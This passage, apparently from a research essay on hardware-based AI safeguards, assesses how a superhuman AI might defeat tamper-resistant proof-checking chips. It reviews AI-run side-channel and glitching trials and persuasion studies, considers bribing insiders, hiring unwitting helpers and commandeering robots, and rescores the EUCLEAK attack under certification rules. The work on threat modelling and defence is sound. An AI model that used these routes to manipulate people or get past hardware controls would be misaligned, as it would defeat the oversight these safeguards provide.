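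Gurram, Idowu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures*, gave an AI agent a harder target. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and their circuit of 161,000 logic gates has separate hardware for every round, so activity from the other rounds hides the one under study. They ran it on an FPGA, a chip that users can configure as almost any circuit. Standard analysis gave a correlation of about 0.11, which was not statistically significant. The agent then switched to subtracting a baseline from the recordings and reached peak correlations above 0.318 for all 16 bytes of the cipher's internal state. It also worked out how the design software had rearranged the bits in each byte.

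Gurram and colleagues report these correlations and maps, but no recovered key. A correlation alone doesn't break a cipher, because the right value has to stand out from 255 wrong ones. In Waligóra's run, the peaks for all 256 values averaged 0.27, so a peak of 0.318 would hardly have stood out. With many more recordings, the peaks for wrong values shrink, and 0.318 could be enough to identify the right one. To make the maps, the agent compared its measurements with the circuit's logical state, which a tester can know in advance but an attacker normally can't. The trial is good evidence that an agent can notice a method has failed and find a better one, which is part of the last of the six stages, but it doesn't demonstrate a break.

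Other trials used recordings that people had already made. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCA-GPT*, built an agent that carries out standard leakage assessments from a one-sentence instruction. They tested it on 13 sets of recordings from smart cards, microcontrollers and FPGAs. With three Chinese language models, it succeeded 88 to 95 per cent of the time and took an average of 253 seconds. An agent without their specialised tools and knowledge base, which draws on 155 documents, never succeeded. The difference came from knowledge that people had written down, which anyone can give to an AI.

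*Revisiting a Masked AES Side-Channel Attack in half a day with AI* (Gagnerot, 2026) describes using a language model to attack recordings of AES with two protections. Georges Gagnerot works at eShard, which sells side-channel software. *Masking* combines each intermediate value with a fresh random number, so power use no longer follows the true value. *Shuffling* carries out the 16 byte operations in a random order. The model reproduced a published attack within an hour. Another hour's work cut the number of recordings needed to find the full key from 15,000 to about 10,000. Working unsupervised overnight, the model tried six alternatives to one step of the attack, and all were worse. The project took half a day of Gagnerot's attention and about 24 hours of computing.

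Gagnerot hadn't done much side-channel work for several years, but he was still an expert, and he insists that a person has to guide the AI. This is also a company's account of its own product, but he names the public recordings and the paper he started from, so other people can check the result. The attack was only partly new, but masking and shuffling are protections that a serious secure chip would have.

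### Finding new leaks on iPhones

The power trials all looked for known kinds of leak. Xu, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, 2026) tested whether AI could discover new places to measure. Their system, SCAgent, found 39 previously unreported ways for an ordinary iPhone app to detect traces of other activity on the phone. The researchers needed physical access only to their test phones, because the app used functions that iOS offers to every app.

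One part of SCAgent reads Apple's documentation and proposes measurements that might reveal private activity, such as which website the user is visiting. Because language models invent things, another part checks that each proposal matches the documentation, that an app without special permissions could carry it out, and that it distinguishes between activities in a test. The system learns from rejected proposals and tries again. Combining old and new leaks, it identified which of 100 apps was open 98.1 per cent of the time, and which of 100 websites the user was visiting 96.7 per cent of the time. The best earlier methods scored 4 percentage points lower on apps and 3 lower on websites. Using only the new leaks, SCAgent scored 95.0 per cent on apps and 90.1 per cent on websites. A smaller test showed that the problem persists in iOS 26.4.2, a recent version. Xu and colleagues told Apple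 about the leaks in January 2026.

These leaks reveal a user's activities, not cryptographic keys. Xu and colleagues exclude power use and electromagnetic radiation, which they say would require different measurements and checks. Finding new physical leaks would probably be harder for an AI, because no manual lists everything a chip gives off, and testing each idea would require equipment instead of a function call. But a guarded machine that runs an AI also offers functions to its programs, and SCAgent suggests that even a present-day AI can search those functions for leaks that specialists have missed.

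### Why fault attacks suit automated search

Two identical glitches often have different effects, because the chip is never in exactly the same electrical state or at exactly the same point in its program. In *Probabilistic Characterization of Voltage Glitching Attacks*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, Filyurina (2026) says that companies do most of the research on glitching, care about results and publish little. To these companies, randomness looks like unreliability, but Filyurina treats it as something to measure.

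If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

A glitch that works once in a thousand tries has a 63 per cent chance of working within 1,000 attempts and a 99.3 per cent chance within 5,000. A machine that makes 20 attempts a second finishes 5,000 in about four minutes. It is harder to find settings that give a glitch more than a negligible chance of working. Keysight says there are billions of possible combinations, and that a blind search could take months or years.

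Most of the evidence on automating this search comes from *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a study by five Keysight employees. They attacked three test boards of the same model, each running three small programs: AES encryption, a password check and a counting loop. They compared two of their own search methods with established ones, and repeated each search ten times.

Both new methods learn from failed attempts. A weak disturbance leaves the program running normally and a strong one crashes the chip, so useful faults tend to lie between the two. RL-Q uses this pattern directly to narrow the search, and keeps a running score for each region of the settings. SOBAS trains a statistical model to predict what each combination of settings will do. Neither is a language model, and both ran on an ordinary laptop.

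The password check is the closest of the three programs to a proof checker, since the attack succeeds when the chip accepts an input it should reject. RL-Q got a wrong password accepted after a median of 698 attempts and 34 seconds, while SOBAS took 3,188 attempts and 142 seconds. The established methods never succeeded within 5,000 attempts. On AES, RL-Q needed only 25 attempts and less than 3 seconds to produce the kind of faulty output that known techniques can use to calculate the key, although Hossain and colleagues didn't calculate it.

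The comparison with older methods overstates the advantage of the new ones, because earlier analysis had narrowed the range of times that the new methods searched by a factor of 10 to 100, while the older methods had to search the whole range. When RL-Q also started from the whole range on AES, it needed roughly 600 attempts, which is still only about a minute of machine time.

A language model did help narrow down when to attack. Hossain and colleagues gave leakage measurements to Grok 4.6, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, and asked it to rank the most promising moments. In two AES tests, its ranking led to a useful fault after 18 and 84 attempts, compared with 129 and 205 for a simple ranking by signal strength. It also did better on one set of password measurements. On another set neither ranking found the right moment, and on the loop the simple ranking was faster. Some of Grok's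 success was due to the prompt, which already contained detailed expert advice on where to look.

### How far to trust the 2026 demonstrations

Three demonstrations of AI-run fault attacks are more dramatic but come with much less detail. In his conference talk *AI go Beep Boop!* (2026), the veteran hardware hacker Adam Laurie said that after six weeks of failed glitching, one conversation with ChatGPT led to a success in seven minutes. He then built an AI-directed attack platform around a $7 circuit board and showed it working live. The live demonstration makes his account more credible, but the speed-up is still an anecdote about a single job. Laurie had already learned a great deal about what didn't work, and presumably some of that went into the conversation. His earlier search was already automatic, so ChatGPT's contribution seems to have been better advice on where to search.

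*Glitching Edge AI*, a training session by van Woudenberg and Velegalati of the GlitchLab team, describes language-model agents that work overnight, glitching a commercial AI accelerator, checking the output of its object-recognition program and adjusting the settings. The glitches made the program miss objects or report ones that weren't there. The course outline gives no success rates or number of attempts, and Keysight sells the equipment. The claim is plausible given GlitchLab's results, but an accelerator can misrecognise an object in many ways, whereas a password check has to fail in one particular way.

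In the remaining demonstration, Anthropic's model Claude ran a fault attack on an early ESP32, a cheap and popular Wi-Fi chip. Even if Claude did everything unaided, this is the weakest evidence of the three about new abilities, because people had published attacks on the chip years before. Hackaday's *The ESP32 Laid Bare* (2019) reports that a hacker known as LimitedResults defeated its secure boot and memory encryption using a home-made glitching device. *Breaking Espressif's ESP32 V3* (Delvaux, Mune and colleagues, 2024) reports that several teams broke the original 2016 version with fault attacks. The manufacturer hardened the chip in 2020, and Delvaux and colleagues then broke that version too. Attacking a chip that nobody has publicly broken would be a better test.

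### How the targets compare with secure elements

| Trial | Target | What the AI or search program did | What people provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waligóra | Unprotected AES on a microcontroller | Wrote the target program, recorded power use, analysed it | Working bench and software tools |
| Gurram and colleagues | AES circuit on an FPGA test board | Ran the measurements and changed method | Test board and circuit |
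| Zhou and colleagues | Recordings from 13 sources | Chose and ran the analysis | Recordings, tools and expert documents |
| Gagnerot | Recordings of masked and shuffled AES | Wrote, tested and improved the analysis | Recordings and direction |
| Xu and colleagues | iPhones | Proposed and tested measurements | Phones and a definition of the attacker |
| Hossain and colleagues | Small programs on test boards | Chose settings, made attempts and interpreted results | Bench and access to the chip's power supply |

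None of these trials extracted a key from a current certified secure element. Most targets were cheap general-purpose chips or test boards that give researchers easy access. Hossain and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a working way to disturb the chip's power, but finding one may be the main problem on a good secure element.

Human research has a similar bias. *Reality Check on Side-Channels* (2025) observes that most public work has used simple microcontrollers. It describes attempted attacks on a fast smartphone processor that executes instructions out of order. Basic approaches failed, and the researchers had to turn to advanced ones such as deep learning. Results on easy targets therefore overstate what the same methods would achieve on harder ones, for people as well as for AI. None of the published trials seems to have included a secure element as a live target, so the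 absence of one from the table should not be read as a failure by AI.

### Limits for a far better mind

Some of what looks like noise in a recording is only ignorance. In the trial by Gurram and colleagues, the other AES rounds hid the signal, but the agent could remove much of their effect by subtraction. A superhuman AI could presumably remove more. Heat also causes random electrical noise, which no analysis can predict. If this noise follows a bell curve, one measured value carries at most

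½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N) bits

of information about the secret, where S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. If S is 1 per cent of N, the limit is 0.0072 bits, and learning a whole 128-bit key takes at least 128 / 0.0072, or about 18,000 such values. An attacker can guess some of the bits and may get many useful values from each recording, so the number of recordings could be much smaller. Intelligence doesn't change the limit for a given set of measurements.

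Designers can make S smaller. In *EM and Power SCA-Resilient AES-256 Through >350× Current-Domain Signature Attenuation*, Das, Danial and colleagues (2021) built an encryption chip that weakens the tell-tale variation in its current more than 350-fold. Power depends on the square of the current, so S falls by a factor of about 120,000. In the example above, the attacker would then need over 2 billion values. Collecting them would take more than three years at 20 recordings a second, about the speed of Waligóra's set-up, with one useful value in each recording. If the device also limited the use of its key to 100 times a day, collecting them would take about 60,000 years.

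This protection covers only the leak that the designers measured. EUCLEAK, for example, relied on differences in timing. An inventive AI would look for another leak like that, and the designers could not use a calculation about power use to tell how strong that leak was.

Physical variation in timing also limits how often fault attacks can succeed. Across 30,000 runs on the GlitchLab boards, the timing of the AES program had a standard deviation of about 146 billionths of a second, while one tick of the chip's clock lasts about 6 billionths. With that much variation, if a glitch had to hit one particular tick, even a perfectly aimed one would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time. SOBAS, however, produced useful AES faults in 60 per cent of its attempts, presumably because hitting any of many different ticks would work. Secure chips often add random delays to make aiming harder, but a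 cleverer attacker could still find a better signal for timing the glitch.

A low success rate hinders an attacker much more if failed attempts can damage the device or erase its keys. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, list damage to the hardware among the standing problems of fault injection. A tamper-responsive device can deliberately make every failure count against the attacker. Suppose a device checks each proof twice, so that a forgery needs two successful glitches, and erases its keys after ten failed attempts. On the password check, SOBAS succeeded in 3.4 per cent of its attempts. If the two glitches were independent and each had that chance, both would work about once in 865 attempts. The attacker would then have about a 1 per cent chance per device and would use up 87 devices on average for each success. With the 60 per cent rate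 that SOBAS reached on AES, the attacker would almost certainly succeed on the first device.

A superhuman AI would therefore try to find the best settings on practice copies before attacking the real target. Tarnovsky could do this because his chips cost pennies. A regulator could make this much harder by controlling who can buy the device, but that would also exclude independent researchers who might find its flaws first.

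An AI can think faster or run more copies of itself, but it can't make a chip restart sooner. Hossain and colleagues found that the computing in their searches took little time compared with the attempts themselves. Ten thousand copies of an AI sharing one bench and one device would therefore spend most of their time waiting. Going faster would require more benches, more devices, and someone to connect them.

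## Whether an AI could get physical access through people

An AI without a body would need people's help both to find a physical attack and to carry it out. A helper needs a laboratory and spare copies of the device to find an attack, but doesn't have to go near anything guarded. Carrying out the attack requires access to the particular device that controls the dangerous machine, so the helper may have to be someone who works at the site.

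Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to make the decisions partly because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people. But people still have to make, install, repair and guard the hardware, and someone at the regulator looks after the signing keys. An AI that couldn't fool the checker could still try the same methods on these people.

### What persuasion experiments have measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. They moved ratings 8.3 points more than a non-political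 chat did, and the AI moved ratings another 4.6 points. Of the people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

In another experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

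These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The fading would matter to an attacker who needed a helper for months, though an AI could keep talking to that person. It would matter much less if the helper needed only a few minutes with a device.

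The AI's lead over the debaters also disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed. People guarding a dangerous AI could impose the same limit, but it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

An AI that is good at changing opinions is not necessarily good at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in 14,779 UK adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, the share of people who signed a real petition was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in one experiment and 19.7 points higher in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero). The extra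 signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed with it.

So a survey of opinions is a poor guide to what an AI could get people to do, and an AI may be better at getting sympathisers to act than at turning loyal employees. Even the petition and the donation required little of people, and both teams paid participants for their attention. An engineer who helps an outsider get into a sealed module risks dismissal and prison, has probably had security training, and can ask a colleague for advice. Researchers can hardly run an experiment in which an AI tries to talk people into a serious crime at work, so the nearest evidence comes from criminal cases with human recruiters.

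### Insiders who took the risk

Outsiders have bribed employees, sometimes from another country. Muhammad Fahd worked from abroad and for several years paid AT&T call-centre staff in the United States to unlock phones and put malicious software on the company's network. One employee received $428,500. In 2021 a US court sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customers' details. An AI with money could presumably make similar offers.

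Other offers fail. In 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian visitor, offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to install malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty.

Support staff would not guard a regulator's keys, but vetting the people who do doesn't remove the problem. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, reported that a 62-year-old American had let the scheme use his identity and top secret clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs, with limited success.

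Some insiders act without being recruited. *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) describes an infrastructure engineer who deleted administrators' accounts at his own company, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin. *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a man who was allegedly unhappy with the Trump administration and willing to give secrets to a foreign country. The FBI set up a dead drop and intercepted the material. An AI might therefore need to find a willing person more than it needs to persuade an unwilling one. But someone who seems willing may be working with the police, and the AI has no easy way to check.

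These cases don't show how often bribery works, because nobody counts the offers that people refuse without reporting or the insiders who never get caught. They also don't show what a much better recruiter could achieve, since the recruiters were human.

### People who don't know what the job is for

A person who doesn't know the purpose of a job could help with a crime without agreeing to one, and AI agents already hire people for ordinary work. In 2026 the company Andon Labs had an agent called Luna open and run a shop in San Francisco. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes the company's account of how Luna found painters, instructed them by phone and paid them afterwards. Luna also found a contractor to build the furniture. According to Moneywise, Luna had a $100,000 budget, wrote the job advertisements and interviewed the two people it hired.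 Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes staff greeting customers and restocking shelves while the AI handles inventory and prices.

In addition to the human help Luna had with the shelves, people at Andon Labs signed the lease and still approve significant purchases. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, adds that Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer. He also describes another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which took requests from about 25 journalists at once, lost track of several orders, and recorded purchases it hadn't made. A superhuman AI would not have Vendo's trouble with bookkeeping, but it might still need a person or company to sign contracts and open accounts.

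RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, makes hiring simpler by letting AI agents pay people for tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of the tasks posted in its first two weeks. Ninety-nine came through software channels instead of the web page, although a person may have been behind some of them. One was to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. The median pay was $25. The site labelled almost every poster as human, including all those that used software, so workers couldn't tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them.

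The tasks attracted tens of thousands of applications, but workers had filled fewer than 3 per cent of the places. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile is little evidence that its owner is available or can solder.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities and could commit physical crimes through them. This seems true of the easy parts of breaking a chip, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building, which almost anyone can do. But few people could place a probe well enough to repeat EUCLEAK, though a novice could learn much better from a superhuman AI than from a research paper.

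An AI would also find it harder to hide its purpose from helpers who work close to the target. Someone who works beside a sealed module probably knows that nobody is supposed to open it. Unless the attack resembles ordinary maintenance, an unwitting helper is more useful for buying and moving spare devices than for the final step.

### Buying laboratory work

Commercial laboratories cut chips open, photograph their layers and rewire them, mostly for companies looking for faults in their own products. Their customers don't need to own an ion-beam workstation or know how to use one. The reported commercial price of Tarnovsky's work, about $200,000, would not be much of an obstacle to an AI that controlled a profitable business.

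Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a similar problem in biology, in which terrorists use an AI to design a virus and hire a chemistry laboratory to make it. They propose guarded DNA synthesisers as the answer. An equivalent check on chip laboratories would be difficult, because examining a chip for faults involves many of the same steps as examining it for weaknesses. The laboratory could ask whether the customer owns the design, but independent security researchers usually don't own it either.

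There seems to be no public case of an AI agent ordering this kind of work. Laboratories normally do defined jobs, but finding a new attack means changing the plan after every result, so the AI would have to direct a long project without making the staff suspicious. Even if it succeeded, it would have only a method and some ruined samples, and would still need someone to reach the real target.

### States and criminal groups

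A state that wanted to defeat the hardware would already have engineers and laboratories, and it might own the device. Suppose a country has agreed to limit the size of its AI training runs, and chips in its own data centres are supposed to report whether it complies. If its government decides to cheat, its engineers can open those chips without bribing or deceiving anyone. They may lack only a method for defeating the tamper resistance, which an AI could supply.

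Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, and argues that advanced AI could remove this check. The check is already weak for chip-breaking, because it takes few people. Two people, Shen and Qin, broke AMD's Milan processors, and six developed TEE.fail. A government could probably find a few engineers willing to do such work, and with a specialist-level AI it might need only one or two with steady hands.

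Governments also have reasons to refuse. A government that helps an AI get past its safeguards may lose control of the AI, and other countries may retaliate if they find out. A criminal group would worry less about diplomatic consequences but would have worse laboratories. It could carry out the attacks on server memory that cost less than $1,000, but it might not be able to break a good secure element.

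### Robots

Robots could eventually replace the helper, but evidence from 2026 suggests that they still depend heavily on people. *Gianna Capezio Rents $30 Humanoid Robot for Cleaning Service* (Reed, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that cleans flats in San Francisco for $30 an hour while a person controls it remotely. *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* (Tom's Hardware) describes a company that records tradespeople with wearable sensors to train robots. The company would have little reason to offer free repairs if robots could already do them well.

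Opening an unfamiliar device and wiring it to instruments is at least as delicate as plumbing, so an AI would probably need human hands for now, but that may change within a secure chip's lifetime. A robot that takes instructions from a remote person could also take them from an AI, and unlike a human, it wouldn't demand a bribe or report the approach. If a data centre used robots for maintenance, an AI could take control of one already inside the building.

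### Requiring several people to agree

Vermeer and Heitzenrater think that persuasion may fail or expose the AI. They suggest making persuasion harder by requiring several people to authorise an action, or by dividing a secret among them.

To divide the secret digit 7 among three people, someone can give two of them random digits, such as 4 and 9, and give the third the digit that makes the total end in 7, which is 4, since 4 + 9 + 4 = 17. Together, the three can recover the secret by adding their digits and taking the last digit of the total. An attacker who bribes any two of them still knows nothing about the secret, because the missing digit could be anything from 0 to 9 and each possibility gives a different secret.

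Suppose each person would yield to an AI's approach with probability 0.1. (This number is invented, since no experiment or court case provides a real one.) If their decisions are independent, all three yield with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 1 time in 1,000. That may be good enough for one site. If the AI tries 1,000 independent sites, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63.

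A rule that works well for one regulator could therefore be inadequate for a thousand laboratories if a failure at any one of them would be a disaster.

The three decisions may not be independent either. Colleagues share a boss, a workplace and much of their information, and the same AI would be talking to all of them. Suppose that at one site in ten some shared pressure, such as a real emergency, raises everyone's chance of yielding to 0.55, while at the other sites it is 0.05. The average is still 0.1, but all three now yield with probability

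0.1 × 0.55<sup>3</sup> + 0.9 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.017,

or about 1 time in 60. Over 1,000 sites, the AI would almost certainly succeed somewhere. In the extreme case where all three always react in the same way, they are no safer than one person.

Adding people helps much less when they are all under the same pressure. Going from three people to five cuts the chance at one site from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 if they decide independently, but only from about 1 in 60 to 1 in 200 under the shared pressure in the example above. Choosing people who work for different organisations and get their information from different places would help more.

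Reporting helps the defenders a great deal. Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time and leaves a site after the first refusal. Half of those who refuse report the approach, and a single report puts every site on guard and ends the campaign. With independent decisions, each site gives the AI a 0.1 per cent chance of success and a 49.95 per cent chance of a report. The chance that it succeeds before anyone reports it is

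0.001 / (0.001 + 0.4995) ≈ 0.002,

or 0.2 per cent, instead of 63 per cent. Even if only one refuser in a hundred made a report, the chance would be about 9 per cent.

| Assumption | All three yield at one site | At least one success in 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, no reports | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| Shared pressure at some sites, no reports | 1 in 60 | Almost certain |
| Independent decisions, half of refusers report | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
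| Shared pressure, half of refusers report | 1 in 60 | 3% |

These figures support Vermeer and Heitzenrater's emphasis on exposure, but they are for an AI that approaches the sites one at a time. Many copies of an AI could approach all 1,000 sites at once, and the warning would help only if it arrived before the helpers had finished. People also have to recognise an approach to report it, and a courier who thinks the parcel is ordinary would have no reason to report anything.

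A published critic of RAND's report considers the multi-person argument one of its better parts, but isn't sure that an AI's chance of success would be vanishingly small. The critic recalls the "AI box" games that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played more than a decade ago. He played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into letting it out, and he often succeeded, though not always. The games are a good reason not to trust a single gatekeeper, but they provide little evidence about several gatekeepers who can consult one another and call for help.

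The critic also asks whether anyone could realistically put layers of people around every weapon, power station, water supply and self-driving car that an AI might misuse. RAND accepts that defenders would have to keep re-examining their security, and the critic thinks this could take years, which would be too slow against a rapidly improving AI. Proof-checking hardware partly addresses this problem, because a device can check every request without a committee beside it. Several people could then guard the regulator's signing key, which would be held at few sites and would do the most damage if stolen. But they could not stop a laboratory that owns a synthesiser from opening it.

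## How certification laboratories score an attack, and what an AI changes

Someone who owns a device can try any attack on it, so its security depends on how difficult the easiest successful attack is. EUCLEAK took years of intermittent analysis and a small probe, while Tarnovsky needed an ion-beam workstation. Certification laboratories compare such attacks on a single scale by assigning points for requirements like time and equipment. The same scale can show roughly how much easier an AI would make an attack.

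### How the points work

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products. European certification bodies score attacks on secure elements and similar chips using a points table in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which draws on the experience of laboratories and chip makers. The EU's own certification scheme uses the same points and thresholds, set out in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). A separate document, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), covers hardware security modules.

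Evaluators score each attack twice and add the results. *Identification* means finding the attack and showing that it works. *Exploitation* means repeating it on another device, and evaluators assume that a different attacker does this by following the first attacker's step-by-step instructions.

| Factor | Levels | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour / a day / a week / a month; over a month; over four months | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 5 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6 / 8 / 10 |
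| Expertise | Layman / proficient / expert / experts in several fields | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public / restricted / sensitive / critical / critical+ | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 9 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 / not practical |
| Devices needed | Under 10 / under 30 / under 100 / over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Equipment | None / standard / specialised / bespoke / several bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
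| Open samples | Public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 5 / 9 | None |

An *expert* can devise new attacks or adapt difficult ones. A *proficient* attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings as a manual describes. *Restricted* design information is what a chip maker shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and only a few individuals have *critical+* information. Equipment is normally *standard* if it costs up to €10,000, *specialised* up to €200,000 and *bespoke* above that. *Open samples* are devices on which evaluators can switch off protections, and the same row covers samples whose secret key the evaluators know.

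Evaluators can also call an attack "not practical", which gives the chip the top rating against that attack regardless of the other factors. That judgment depends on what the chip protects. An attack that takes a week is useless if the issuer cancels a card's keys within days of a reported loss, but one that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card holds a key for the whole system.

An attack can also be impractical because it uses up too many devices. When repeating an attack, the limit is 500 devices or

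n / (1 + (log n)<sup>3</sup>),

whichever is smaller, where n is the number of devices the maker expects to produce and the logarithm is to base 10. Take the earlier example of a proof checker that costs an attacker 87 devices on average for each successful forgery. If the maker sells a million, those 87 devices are worth 4 points. If it makes only 1,000, the limit is 1,000 / 28, or about 35, so the attack counts as not practical. Restricting supply therefore helps even against a very intelligent attacker, unless it finds a glitch that works more often.

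### What the top rating promises

The total for an attack determines which attackers the chip resists, as far as that attack is concerned:

| Attack potential that the chip resists | Lowest total that earns this rating |
|---|---|
| High | 31 |
| Moderate | 25 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21 |
| Basic | 16 |

An attack that scores 15 or less leaves the chip with no rating.

The highest evaluation level, AVA_VAN.5, requires a product to resist attackers with high attack potential, and the level below, AVA_VAN.4, requires it to resist those with moderate potential. A draft European standard, *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), uses both levels for secure elements.

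A chip can therefore earn the top rating even if its evaluators know how to break it, as long as every attack they know of scores at least 31. "High" refers to a band of attackers that the method defines, not to every possible attacker. The rating also covers only attacks that the evaluators found or considered. The Joint Interpretation Library suggests about three person-months of testing for a completely new chip. If each of the 80 or so evaluations that missed EUCLEAK had taken one person-month, they would have totaled more than six person-years, though spread over every kind of attack.

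FIPS 140-3, the current version of the US standard, lists the protections a module must have instead of scoring how hard it is to attack. At Level 4, the highest level, the module must detect attempts to penetrate its enclosure from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected keys. It must also protect itself against voltages and temperatures outside its normal range. A tester can confirm these protections without estimating how long a clever attacker would take to get around them. A Level 4 certificate is therefore good evidence that a module is tamper-responsive, but it doesn't include a score that could be adjusted for an AI's advantages.

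An older scheme, which IBM engineers described in 1991, sorts the attackers themselves into three classes. *Clever outsiders* are intelligent but know little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. *Knowledgeable insiders* have specialist training, some access to the system and better tools. *Funded organisations* can assemble teams of specialists and buy the best equipment. These classes suited human attackers because people with rare skills usually work where the equipment is. A specialist-level AI fits none of them, because it would have a funded organisation's expertise but, until it found helpers, less equipment than a clever outsider.

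### Scoring EUCLEAK for a human team

EUCLEAK is a good example because Roche recorded most of the information needed for the table. The scores below illustrate the method and are not a laboratory's rating. The attacker wants to extract the signing key from the chip inside a YubiKey.

The project to find the attack lasted two years with long pauses, which is well over a month, so it earns 5 points for time. The rules allow a sixth point beyond four months, but only as an exception that evaluators must justify with measurements. As far as Roche knows, nobody had previously shown that this method of division could leak secrets, so the work needed an expert, which earns another 5 points. He had no confidential design information and used only a few devices, so those two factors earn nothing.

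Equipment is harder to score. The Joint Interpretation Library lists electromagnetic measuring stations as specialised, which gives 3 points, although the whole set-up cost about €10,000, a price that suggests "standard". The practice card on which Roche could set the key was cheap and on open sale. However, it was not public knowledge that the card could stand in for a YubiKey, and the rules treat such a "sibling product" as restricted, which gives 2 points. The total for finding the attack is 15.

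Repeating the attack takes a few minutes with the device and about 24 hours of computing. That is slightly more than a day, which scores 4 points. A proficient person with complete instructions should be enough, which scores 2 points, and specialised equipment adds 4, for a total of 10.

The combined score is 25, which is in the Moderate band and 6 points below the 31 needed for the top rating. Another evaluator could score the attack higher or lower. Counting the sixth point for time, experts in several fields, and an expert to repeat the attack would raise the score to 30. That is still below 31, so on this scoring the vulnerable chips did not meet the level for which most of them were certified.

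Later events fit this result. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK: More products vulnerable to cloning attack*, some products certified by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, apparently had the flaw and needed new certificates because only their updated software met the criteria. In 2026 BSI again gave the highest level to a group of Infineon chips that includes a model Roche had suspected of having the flaw. But most chips already in use can't receive a corrected library. As far as Roche knew in March 2025, the oldest affected family, which includes the YubiKey's chip, had no corrected version.

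The score also changes when other people learn about an attack. Once the certification bodies decide that a new technique is mature, evaluators stop giving points for the time and expertise spent developing it. For EUCLEAK, this could remove up to 10 points and leave an unchanged chip with no rating.

### Scoring it again with an AI

A specialist-level AI could have a similar effect before anyone publishes the attack. The estimate below assumes that the AI directs the work and one person handles the equipment. It gives the AI credit only where records of human attacks or trials of current AI systems support doing so.

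The score for the expertise needed to find the attack falls from 5 points to 2. The AI is assumed to be able to do the inventive part, but its helper still has to place a probe and run a measuring station. No published trial has shown an AI guiding a complete beginner through this work, so the score for the expertise needed to repeat the attack stays at 2.

The score for time spent finding the attack falls from 5 points to 3, assuming the AI needs between a week and a month. The longest part of Roche's project was working out how the chip did its division, which was largely analysis, and Gagnerot's language model improved on a published attack in about two hours. But that model started with recordings, and Roche needed about seven hours to make his first set. Kondziela's team knew what to look for and still spent two weeks without getting a clean enough signal, so there is little basis for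 assuming less than a week.

The score for time to repeat the attack falls from 4 to 3, because Roche expects better software to cut the computing time to under an hour. The score for design knowledge is already 0, so it can't fall. The scores for samples and equipment stay the same.

| Factor | Finding, human team | Finding, with AI | Repeating, human team | Repeating, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
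| Elapsed time | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
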